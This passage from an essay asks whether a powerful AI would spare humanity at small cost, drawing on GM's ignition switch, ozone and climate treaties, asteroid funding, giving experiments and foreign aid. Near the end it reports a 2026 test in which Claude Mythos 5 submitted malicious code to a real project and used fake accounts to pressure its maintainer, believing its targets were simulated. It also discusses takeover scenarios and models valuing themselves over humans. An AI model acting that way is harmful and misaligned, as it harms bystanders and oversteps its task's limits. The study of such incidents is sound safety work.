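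Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is believable because a few hundred researchers can choose among the leading companies, and many of them worry about AI. It works best for practices that candidates and customers can see and that don't slow the company down. Amodei admits that the strategy is more effective for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks running both races isn't worth it if even the best company's practices aren't good enough.

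Developers can also make expensive safety measures affordable by using them selectively. Suppose a carefully checked AI system costs 100 times as much to run as an ordinary one. Using it for everything would ruin a company, but using it for one task in 1,000 would raise total running costs by about 10 percent, and for one task in 10,000 by about 1 percent. Banks do something similar when they require two signatures only on large transfers.

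Reserving expensive checks for dangerous tasks could work well when the danger is plain, as with changing the code that trains the next model, but other dangerous tasks are harder to identify. A misaligned AI might deliberately do damage during an ordinary task, where only the cheap checks applied. Companies would therefore have to design their systems so that an AI doing routine work couldn't access anything critical.

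### Whether a cheap concession does much

The six-week delay may have reduced Anthropic's lead by much less than half. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is presumably small mainly because Anthropic is still doing research. A training run that starts in January can use what the company has learned since November and so make up most of the lost time.

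If that is right, the company gave up about 3 percent of a three-month lead in capabilities. Customers might still have to wait six weeks longer for the next product, which would be a larger commercial loss. But Amodei can't consistently claim both that the delay sacrificed a lot of technical progress and that it postponed the dangers of that progress by only a few days.

The same group has estimated the effects of other measures. The figures below are rough medians for the case where companies apply each measure consistently, either from early 2027 or throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

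| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| Limiting research on capabilities to 15% of computing power | Runaway improvement of AI by AI | 1 year |

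A repeated wait has more effect than a single late start because it delays the help that each generation of models provides in building the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a repeated 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

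Larsen and Dean's limit on computing power would gain the most time, and it needn't cost much money. In their hypothetical example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64 to 19 percent. It raises the share that serves paying customers from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for safety and other research that doesn't advance capabilities from 4 to 11 percent. Its revenue might well rise. But it would soon fall behind if its rivals didn't follow, so no company is likely to do this alone.

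Measures that work by slowing a company down tend to reduce risk only slightly if they disadvantage the company only slightly. A delay short enough to preserve almost all of the company's lead barely postpones the dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any company could offer without an agreement that included China.

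Other measures make AI safer at a given level of ability, and some of these may be useful without much expense or delay. If Anthropic's extra security prevents the theft of its next model, it will have been worthwhile even if it delays the model by only three days. In Gan's model, a lab that diverts computing power from its customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying its own research. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Cutting capabilities research as well would lower either result by at most one more percentage point.

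These results come from a model that assumes more computing power for safety research reliably produces knowledge that prevents disasters. Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work. Gan's modeled lab also has no competitors. A real company that gave its customers slower or weaker service would lose some of them to a rival, along with part of the income that pays for its research.

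## Cheap precautions in other industries and in treaties

AI companies have a short record on safety, and nobody yet knows whether they have spent enough on it. In some older cases, a precaution was also cheap and the outcome is known. For years General Motors (GM) declined to fix a dangerous part, though the fix would have cost less than a dollar a car. In the same era, almost every government in the world agreed to give up a very useful family of chemicals.

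### The ignition switch

In 2002 GM began selling the Saturn Ion, a small car whose ignition key turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags.

GM admitted the facts of the case in a deal with federal prosecutors, which is attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) filed by the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York. Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the ignition switch didn't meet GM's standard for how hard the key should be to turn. The engineer in charge, who told the supplier he was "tired of the switch from hell", approved it anyway. GM then used it in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models.

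Customers complained almost immediately. In November 2004 GM engineers began considering remedies, including a stronger switch and a key with a smaller opening for the key ring, which would have cost less than a dollar a car. They closed the inquiry four months later after deciding that none of the remedies was "an acceptable business case". At a congressional hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), Representative Diana DeGette said that, according to GM's documents, the cost increase the company found unacceptable was 57 cents.

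GM started putting a stronger switch in new cars in 2006. *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (The Truth About Cars, 2014) reports that the change added 90 cents per car in parts and about $400,000 in tooling. Equipping all 2.59 million of the cars that GM eventually recalled would therefore have cost about $2.7 million. GM paid $900 million, more than 300 times as much, to settle the criminal case. It had acknowledged 15 deaths by then, while Bloomberg (2015) reported at least 124 deaths linked to the faulty switch.

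| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | The engineer in charge approves the switch despite the failed tests |
| July 2004 | A mother of three dies in an Ion after its airbags fail to open |
| June 2005 | Two GM safety executives find that a knee can turn off a Cobalt, and GM tells the press this isn't a safety concern |
| April 2006 | The engineer orders a stronger switch for new cars but keeps the old part number |
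| 2007 | A police officer and university researchers connect a fatal crash to the position of the key |
| Spring 2012 | GM engineers trace the airbag failures to the switch |
| February 2014 | GM announces the first recall |

### Why less than a dollar was too much

GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall took so long. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers argued about cost because they didn't realize they were dealing with a safety defect (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014). The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 knew that the cars stalled but didn't know that turning the key also disabled the airbags, so they were weighing 57 cents against sparing drivers an annoyance. Valukas wrote in his report that cost "would have been immaterial" if they had classified the problem correctly (quoted in MPR News,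 *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014).

Engineers can have good reason to turn down a cheap improvement. A car has thousands of parts, and spending an extra dollar on each of a thousand of them would add $1,000 to its cost. Engineers have to refuse most such requests, just as Bernard Arnault has to refuse most people who want $77. But the GM engineers could have found out that the switch was unusual. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes might be dangerous and wanted to fix the switch whatever it cost, but his colleagues overruled him.

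The way GM divided its work also made the fix harder to justify. Engineers weighed the price of the part against a tight budget, while the legal department dealt with the crashes. In 2013 GM paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit over one woman's death, enough to cover the extra cost of the stronger switch in more than five million new cars. An engineer who approved the extra 90 cents would have had to defend it immediately and would have received no credit for preventing a lawsuit.

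Valukas also found that the switch had gone through "an astonishing number of committees", as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), and that it was very hard to identify anyone who had decided anything. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes his account of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan, then leaves and does nothing.

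Admitting the fault would have cost GM far more than the part. One engineer could put a better switch in new cars just by authorizing the change. He kept the old part number, which hid the change from the colleagues who later investigated the crashes. But to repair the cars already on the road, GM would have had to tell its regulator and its customers that it had sold dangerous cars. In 2005 a manager left the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. The bulletin offered drivers a small insert for their keys, but only about 430 drivers received one.

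By law, GM had five working days to report a safety defect after identifying it. It took about 20 months, partly because managers wanted an answer ready for every question the regulator, the press or customters might ask. The longer GM waited, the harder it became to own up, and some managers worried openly about how the delay would look. In June 2013, while they were still preparing, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit some trees and the driver's airbag failed to open.

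The regulator could have forced GM to act, but it twice considered investigating the Cobalt's airbags, in 2007 and 2010, and decided against it. It also had little power to punish GM. At a second hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Jan Schakowsky noted that the maximum fine for failing to report the defect was $35 million. GM's revenue was more than $150 billion a year, so it took in that much in about two hours.

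GM acted very differently once the defect was public. It dismissed 15 employees, added 35 safety investigators, and by mid-June 2014 had announced 44 recalls that year, covering more than 20 million vehicles. Its managers could now get into more trouble for hiding a fault than for reporting one.

### Montreal and Kyoto

Governments have also had to decide whether to pay for precautions. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields Earth from harmful sunlight. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, wealthy countries agreed to limit their emissions of greenhouse gases, which warm the climate.

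The treaties had very different results. By 2007 global emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent. The United States, which had led the campaign for the Montreal Protocol, never ratified Kyoto, and many countries that did ratify it weren't meeting their obligations. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) attributes the difference mainly to what the US expected to gain and lose from each treaty.

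In the following table, the figures for Montreal come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and those for Kyoto come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The two sources used different methods and prices from different years, so the comparison is rough.

| Action | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| All parties comply with Montreal | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
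| The US makes Montreal's cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All parties comply with Kyoto | About $12 billion | About $325 billion |

If every country complied with the Montreal Protocol, the US could expect about $170 of benefits for each dollar it spent. It could expect about $65 even if it acted alone, so it had a reason to comply whatever other countries did. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it could expect about four cents for each dollar, even if every other party complied.

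Both treaties were affordable. Kyoto's $325 billion cost was only about 4 percent of one year's US economic output, and the country would have paid it over decades. The government rejected Kyoto because officials thought Americans would get too little in return.

The estimates for Montreal depend heavily on how much weight the government gave to the distant future. Most of the benefit came from preventing about five million skin cancer deaths by 2165, and the agency chose a low discount rate. At 5 percent a year, a death prevented a century later would have counted for less than a hundredth as much as one prevented immediately. The agency may also have wanted the treaty to look good. Sunstein replies that he is explaining what officials believed at the time, and no systematic study then suggested that Montreal was a bad deal for the US.

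National costs and benefits don't fully explain governments' positions on CFCs. Europeans were also at risk of skin cancer, but most European governments resisted strict limits at first. The United Kingdom exported a lot of CFCs, and its government listened closely to a large manufacturer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The American manufacturer DuPont had also fought regulation, and one of its executives had told the Senate that the danger was "purely speculative". DuPont changed its position in 1986, when it was making good progress on substitutes and could expect to sell more of them if its foreign competitors had to give up CFCs as well. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw the same opportunity, and by 1990 European governments wanted a complete phase-out.

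Poorer countries expected to gain less from the Montreal Protocol, so richer countries offered them better terms. Poorer countries could increase their use of CFCs for ten years before having to cut it, and they could draw on a fund that started at $400 million. Countries that didn't comply with the treaty could also face trade sanctions.

Sunstein's explanation fits both treaties well, but two treaties are a small sample and differ in other ways. Magraw (2008) objects that climate change results from a much broader range of activities than ozone loss and requires many more measures. Replacing the gas in a refrigerator is much easier than replacing a country's power stations. But making climate policy cheaper wouldn't remove the obstacle Sunstein describes. Orszag and Dinan (2008) agree that a well-designed global policy would reduce the total cost of cutting emissions, but they doubt it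 would do much to change which countries benefit.

### What a kept promise shows

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone threatening to punish them. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded that enforcement isn't very important. In their view, when governments do break a treaty, it is usually because the wording is vague, they lack the means to comply, or events are beyond their control.

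The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disagree in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less often, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

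Governments can likewise choose treaties that are easy to keep. If a country is going to reduce its pollution by 10 percent anyway, it can promise a 10 percent reduction and comply without changing its plans. Downs and colleagues therefore measure the "depth" of a treaty by how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it.

They use tariffs to show why deep treaties need enforcement. Suppose two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both would benefit if they both lowered their tariffs, but each would benefit more if only the other did. As the agreed reduction gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, a country will keep to a 5 percent reduction if cheating would suspend the treaty for two periods. Even the threat of ending the treaty forever can't sustain a reduction of more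 than about 37 percent.

American compliance with the original Montreal Protocol is weak evidence that governments keep difficult promises, because the US had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. Many countries also reduced their CFCs earlier and further than the protocol required.

Other scholars give treaties more credit. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes a growing body of research suggesting that international law and institutions matter. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues were answering, argue that openness can serve much of the purpose of punishment, because a government has less to gain from cheating if it expects others to find out quickly. They also point out that sanctions are costly and that only powerful countries can impose them alone.

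It is also hard to know what a country would have done without a treaty. Some governments may have reduced their CFCs early because they expected the treaty. Manufacturers had more reason to develop substitutes if they expected to sell them around the world, and governments learned from the negotiations about a danger that some of them might have ignored. If the treaty caused the early reductions in these ways, Downs and colleagues' measure would understate its depth.

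A treaty can also do a lot of good even if countries often break it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, treats compliance and effectiveness as separate questions. If countries promise to halve their pollution but cut it by only 30 percent, they have broken the treaty but still achieved more than countries that promised a 10 percent cut and made it.

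An easy treaty may also lead to a harder one. Three years after agreeing to halve their use of CFCs, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to eliminate them by 2000. This is the best evidence against dismissing easy promises. But the stricter limits came with a fund for poorer countries and a threat of trade sanctions, and governments might not have accepted them without those incentives. Downs and colleagues' warning also applies to companies. An AI developer that keeps a promise to publish its safety policy has given little evidence that it would keep a promise to pause, and Anthropic has already dropped such a promise.

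### Looking for asteroids

An asteroid at least 140 metres wide hits Earth about once every 20,000 years and could devastate a region. If astronomers find one decades in advance, a spacecraft may be able to push it off course. NASA showed that this was possible in 2022, when it crashed a probe into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

The US fairly promptly took the cheapest precaution against asteroids, which was to search for the largest ones. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. It reached that goal by about 2011, typically spending only a few million dollars a year. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA replied in 2007 that this would cost about $1 billion and that it couldn't afford a new programme.

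In 2009 NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year on the search. The US National Research Council said in *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) that this was too little to meet Congress's goal, and described what NASA could do with budgets from $10 million to $250 million a year. The largest would pay for a thorough search and a test of how to deflect an asteroid.

Spending on asteroid protection rose to about $40 million in 2014 and roughly $250 million a year by the mid-2020s. The White House requested about the same amount again for 2026, although it wanted to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half. Spending therefore reached the council's highest figure about 15 years late, and after adjusting for inflation it was still about a third short. Much of the money is for a space telescope that NASA plans to launch in 2027. In 2022 the agency proposed delaying the telescope by two years,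 partly to pay for other missions. Astronomers have found fewer than half of the asteroids that Congress wanted them to find by 2020.

In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and broken glass injured many of the roughly 1,500 people who sought medical help. The scare probably helped to raise the budget, but spending had already started to rise, and NASA was also looking for asteroids that astronauts could visit.

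It isn't obvious that the government should have paid sooner. Suppose ten years of searching at $250 million a year would let people prevent any impact by a 140-metre asteroid over the next century. The chance of such an impact is about 0.5 percent, so the search would pay for itself if the average impact did at least $500 billion of damage. An impact on a large city might do much more, but most would be in the ocean or somewhere nearly empty. The case for the search is stronger if we also count larger asteroids, which do far more damage.

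### Why the price was a poor guide

The share of its resources that each payer would have given up doesn't predict what it did.

| Precaution | Approximate cost to the payer | Who would mainly benefit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger ignition switch | 0.002% of GM's annual revenue | Drivers and passengers | GM refused, then fixed only new cars |
| The largest asteroid programme | 0.007% of annual US government spending | People in the path of a rare impact | Funding arrived about 15 years late |
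| The Montreal Protocol | 0.5% of annual US output | Americans, along with everyone else | The US Senate approved it unanimously |
| The Kyoto Protocol | 4% of annual US output | Mostly people in other countries | The US never ratified it |

GM refused the cheapest of these precautions, while the US government accepted one that would take a share of its economy hundreds of times larger. The government had more to gain, because the people who would pay for replacing CFCs were largely the same people who would avoid skin cancer. At GM, engineers had to find the money for the switch, but the people it would save were customers.

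Whether people could see the danger also mattered. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which soon grew as large as the United States and drew wide public attention. GM's ignition switch, by contrast, killed people in crashes that looked ordinary. After a passenger died in an Ion in November 2004, the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide. GM's investigators did not learn that someone had changed the switch until an expert working for a dead woman's family took two of them apart and compared them.

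Enforcement was most important where those paying for the precaution had little to gain from it. The US would have cut its CFCs without any threat of sanctions, but some other countries needed money, extra time or the fear of losing trade to do the same. NASA missed its 2020 deadline without any penalty. GM could earn back the maximum fine in two hours, and it didn't recall the cars until lawyers for the victims had uncovered most of the story.

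## What people and current AI models give when giving is cheap

Much of Paul Christiano's optimism comes from his belief that humans would devote far more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. Economists have spent decades measuring how much people give to strangers, often with the dictator game. In this game, an experimenter gives one person some money and lets them pass any part of it to someone else, who has to accept the result. The two usually don't learn each other's names, so someone who wanted only money would keep it all.

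*Dictator games* (Engel 2011) combined the results of more than 600 versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum of money with another. On average, people gave away about 28 percent of the money. More than a third gave nothing, about one in six split it evenly, and about one in twenty gave all of it.

An AI that behaved like the average player would leave humanity far more than one planet. But the players were sharing money that a researcher had just handed them, and they may have cared what the researcher thought. An AI that had taken over would have no reason to care what anyone thought of it. When even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. When players could see the recipients and learn something about them, they gave more, about half of the money.

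In 2014 Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data and confirmed most of his conclusions, but they found that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other person. Humanity would be in that person's position after an AI takeover, because it would mainly be hoping that the AI didn't take Earth.

### How giving responds to its price

In the usual game, a player gives up a dollar for every dollar the other person gets. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied this price. They gave 176 economics students tokens to divide with an anonymous partner, and changed how much a token was worth to each of the two. If a token was worth 10 cents to the student and 40 cents to the partner, the partner got a dollar for every 25 cents the student gave up. Each student made at least eight such decisions, and the experimenters carried out one of them,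 chosen at random.

| What the giver lost for each $1 the partner got | Average share of tokens given |
|---|---|
| $4.00 | 8.5% |
| $3.00 | 20% |
| $2.00 | 21% |
| $1.00 | 23% |
| $0.50 | 31% |
| $0.33 | 32% |
| $0.25 | 37% |

Students clearly gave more when giving was cheaper, but a price 16 times lower made them give only about four times as many tokens. Just the last of the five groups, which had fewer than 40 students, faced the highest and lowest prices.

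The averages combine students who behaved very differently. Forty students, or 23 percent, kept everything at every price, so making it cheaper to help had no effect on them. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to treat humanity the same way. Another 25 students always split the money equally. They gave up fewer tokens when giving was cheap, because each token was then worth more to their partners. With 40 tokens, they had to give up 32 to reach an equal split when giving a dollar cost $4, but only eight when it cost 25 cents.

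Eleven students gave all their tokens to their partner, a stranger, when a dollar for the partner cost them less than a dollar, and gave nothing when it cost more. They had linear preferences and valued a dollar for the partner as much as a dollar for themselves.

Students gave away about the same share of a larger pot as of a smaller one. When each dollar given cost them a dollar, they gave 24.5 percent of $6 and 23 percent of $10. This is consistent with Ryan Greenblatt's version of slight caring, in which an agent sets aside a share of whatever it has. But the pots differed by only $4, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent would do with an extra galaxy.

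The last group of students also made a different kind of choice. The experimenters fixed a split, such as $1 for the student and $13 for the partner, and let the student shrink both amounts in proportion. Cutting the partner's $13 to $7.80 would also cut the student's $1 to 60 cents. A purely selfish student would never shrink the amounts, but about 23 percent of the students were willing to lose money to reduce what their partner got.

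Andreoni and Miller defined the price of giving as what the giver lost relative to what the recipient gained, whereas the tiny-fraction argument compares what the giver loses with what the giver owns. A millionaire who had to spend $100 to get $1 to a beggar would give up very little of his fortune, but a lot relative to what the beggar received. An AI might likewise see sparing humanity as taking a tiny fraction of its resources, but a lot relative to what humans would gain.

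### Avoiding the request

Outside the laboratory, people can often overlook a chance to give, which is hard to do in a dictator game. *Avoiding the Ask* (Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman, 2017) reports an experiment run with the Salvation Army, a charity whose volunteers ring bells and collect money outside American shops before Christmas. For four days in December 2009, the researchers stationed bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. Some of the time, the ringers avoided eye contact and said nothing except to thank people who gave. The rest of the time, they greeted shoppers and said, "Please give today."

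Asking raised the number of givers and the total donations by 45 to 69 percent. But when a ringer was asking at only one of the doors, nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door chose another, while very few avoided a silent ringer. Donations ranged from 30 cents a minute with one silent ringer to a dollar a minute with two who asked.

The researchers acknowledge some flaws in their design. They overlooked a side door shoppers were using, and although they counted 17,622 people going in or out, they had only 16 blocks of time to compare. A later experiment with the same design also found that shoppers avoided the request.

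Andreoni and colleagues think the shoppers who went to another door were kind people who knew they would feel sorry for the needy and give if someone asked. A selfish shopper could have just walked past the bell. Other economists put more weight on social pressure, the discomfort of refusing someone face to face. On both accounts, much of the giving depended on a person standing at the door. In a laboratory version by Jason Dana and two colleagues, players could divide $10 with another person or leave with $9, in which case the other person would never hear about the game. Many took the $9, although they could have divided the $10 by keeping $9 and giving $1 away.

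An AI might also care slightly about people but act on that concern only when something drew its attention to them. It would have much more control over its attention than a shopper has.

The sociologists Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer proposed a rule that is more encouraging for the tiny-fraction argument. Under their "low-cost hypothesis", attitudes predict behaviour best when acting on them takes little sacrifice. In surveys in Germany and Switzerland, they found that concern for the environment went along with easy acts such as recycling, but much less with harder ones such as giving up a car. If the hypothesis also applied to AIs, a slight concern for humans would matter most for concessions as small as sparing Earth.

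Some researchers doubt that the rule holds in general. The psychologist Florian Kaiser and his colleagues treat the probability p that a person does something as depending on the person's attitude and the difficulty of the act:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude − difficulty.

Suppose Anna's concern for the environment is one unit stronger than Karl's. If Karl does something half the time, Anna does it 73 percent of the time. If it becomes four units easier, Karl does it 98 percent of the time and Anna 99 percent. The difference in attitude then hardly matters, because almost everyone does the easy thing. Social norms can have a similar effect. Marc Keuschnigg and Fabian Kratz found that the low-cost hypothesis holds less well where people feel that others strongly expect them to recycle.

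The students who paid to make a stranger poorer don't fit Kaiser's formula, which implies that anyone will do a good deed if it is easy enough. If the formula were right, that would be very good news about superintelligence. At the supermarket, giving was easy on all four days, but three words still made a large difference to donations.

### Aid and the cost of ending extreme poverty

Governments could also help strangers by giving a small share of what they have. In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid. The 34 main donors gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their combined income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the target.

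The donors had given 0.34 percent in 2024, according to an OECD summary (2026). Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid then fell by 23.1 percent in a year, the largest drop on record. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall and is now the least generous of the 34 donors relative to the size of its economy, according to the German broadcaster DW. In June, the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecast another fall of 6.9 percent in 2026, which would bring aid to its lowest level since 2014.

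The donors' economies grew by 1.7 percent in 2025, according to the OECD, yet they cut aid by almost a quarter. In 2020, when the pandemic shrank their economies by about 4 percent, they increased aid by 4 percent. Their generosity evidently depended much more on their priorities than on what they could afford.

Ending extreme poverty would also cost a small share of the world's income. If governments knew exactly how far each household fell below $2.15 a day, the usual threshold, they could make up every shortfall for about 0.08 percent of global output. But a country's household survey typically covers between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000, so officials have to guess who is poor from clues such as what a house is made of. They inevitably give money to some people who don't need it and too little to some who do.

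*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys from 23 countries to find the cheapest way to distribute cash payments, and estimates that ending extreme poverty would cost roughly 0.3 percent of global output. The 2026 update covers 34 countries that contain 76 percent of the world's poor. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 13 percent to 1 percent would cost $211 billion a year, four times the cost with perfect information about who is poor. Extending the result to the whole world gives $304 billion a year, or 0.28 percent of global output.

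That figure assumes that existing aid continues and leaves out the effects of such large payments on prices and jobs. Spending that much would also still leave a small number of people in poverty. With a newer, higher poverty line of $3 a day, the cost in the 34 countries would be 64 percent higher. But even if the estimate is too low by half, rich countries could afford it. If the donors had met the 0.7 percent target in 2025, they would have given about $295 billion more, which is almost the entire $304 billion.

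*End of extreme poverty*, a call for action by Karlan, Blumenstock and Youssoufou (2026), argues that ending extreme poverty is within reach because the price is low. It estimates that about 800 million people were in extreme poverty in 2025. The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks ending poverty is unaffordable. But anyone who predicted from the low price that rich countries would pay would have been wrong every year so far.

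Donors have other uses for the money. Major donors are putting higher military spending ahead of aid, according to *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute that studies armed conflict. Donors' own interests also influence who gets the aid. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the 34 donors and EU institutions, while the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Donors also counted as aid $23 billion that they spent on refugees within their own borders.

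Defenders of the tiny-fraction argument can fairly reply that 0.26 percent is a lot. It is 26 million times the ten-billionth that an AI might lose through a month's delay. An AI as generous to humanity as rich countries are to poor ones could easily spare Earth. But governments give partly because they answer to voters, some of whom care about foreign aid, and because they have allies and reputations to think about, and an AI without rivals would have none of these reasons.

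### What billionaires give

Billionaires also tend to give away a small but far from negligible share of their wealth. Forbes regularly scores the 400 richest Americans on the share of their fortune they have given away, counting only money that has reached charities, not money still held in their own foundations. In the early 2020s, most of those it scored had given less than 5 percent, and only around ten had given 20 percent or more.

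Bernard Arnault has probably given more than the $100 million that one commenter credited him with, though Yudkowsky wouldn't expect him to give a stranger $77. In 2019 his family and his company, LVMH, pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the fire. That was roughly three million times $77, or about 0.13 percent of the $170 billion fortune he later had. Some of the money came from LVMH's other shareholders. In 2023 the family promised €10 million to Restos du Cœur, a French charity that feeds the poor.

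Both gifts went to famous French causes and attracted a lot of publicity. The Notre-Dame pledge came a day after the family of François Pinault, Arnault's rival in the luxury business, pledged €100 million. Arnault may well have cared about the cathedral, but rivalry and reputation could help explain the timing and size of the gift.

### Generosity in language models

Researchers have tried these games on language models, though nobody can yet test a superintelligence. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 tended to be more generous and cooperative than the typical person. It acted as if it gave equal weight to its own winnings and its partner's, much like the 11 students who gave tokens to whoever would get more from them.

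Models that reason at length before answering may be less generous. In 2025 Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University gave models 100 points each to keep or put into a common pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally among the players, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did better by keeping its points. An OpenAI model that answered without extended reasoning contributed 96 percent of the time, while one that reasoned first contributed 20 percent.

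This result fits Steven Byrnes's worry about AIs that rely less on imitating people. But it comes from one kind of game and from models that are now well out of date. The reasoning model may also have treated the game as a puzzle about scoring the most points.

A more basic difficulty is that a student who gives away $5 goes home with $5 less, while a model has no use for the points it gives away. Its training data probably also included many descriptions of these games, and its developers have trained it to come across as kind. Researchers therefore can't tell from a game in which the model has nothing to lose whether it has real concern or a habit of choosing answers that sound generous.

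In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between many pairs of imaginary outcomes and used the choices to estimate how much the models valued each outcome. They found cases in which models valued themselves above humans. These choices were hypothetical too, so the models gave up nothing whichever outcome they picked.

### A stranger in the way of a task

Researchers can learn more when a model is trying to complete a task, because training does reward models for success. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people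 and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the situation in simulations to find out why the model did this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

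During the exercise, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. The researchers saw similar behaviour in models from other companies, although it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. If an agent convinces itself that nobody will get hurt, it will see no need to give up anything to spare people, however much it says it cares about them.

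Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model says it believes it is in a simulation. This matters for the tiny-fraction argument because people might look for signs of slight kindness by asking a model what it values. Mythos 5 could recognize the harm when asked about it, but this often didn't affect what it did while it had a task to finish.

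However, leaving the maintainer alone may not have been a small concession. If the attack was the model's best chance of getting the data, the model could have failed the task without it. An experiment closer to the question about Earth would let a model succeed either by hurting a bystander or by taking 1 percent longer. Researchers could then shorten the delay and see whether the model chose the harmful route less often. It would be a bad sign if the model kept choosing that route even when the other took only a second longer.

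Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that such behaviour isn't inevitable, but they also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Experimenters could let people give in secret to measure how much an audience affects them. It is much harder to convince a capable model that nobody is watching, and an AI that had taken over the world would know that nobody was.

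## How the strong have treated weaker peoples and species

In laboratory games, people share money that a researcher has just given them. An AI that had taken over would face a different choice, because it would control the land, water and air that people already depended on. The closest human parallels are cases where a powerful state controls what a weaker people or a wild species needs to live.

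### Peoples who avoid contact

Some Indigenous peoples refuse contact with the rest of the world. They know outsiders exist, and many have been attacked by them or grew up hearing about attacks. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the campaign group Survival International, counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, including 124 in Brazil.

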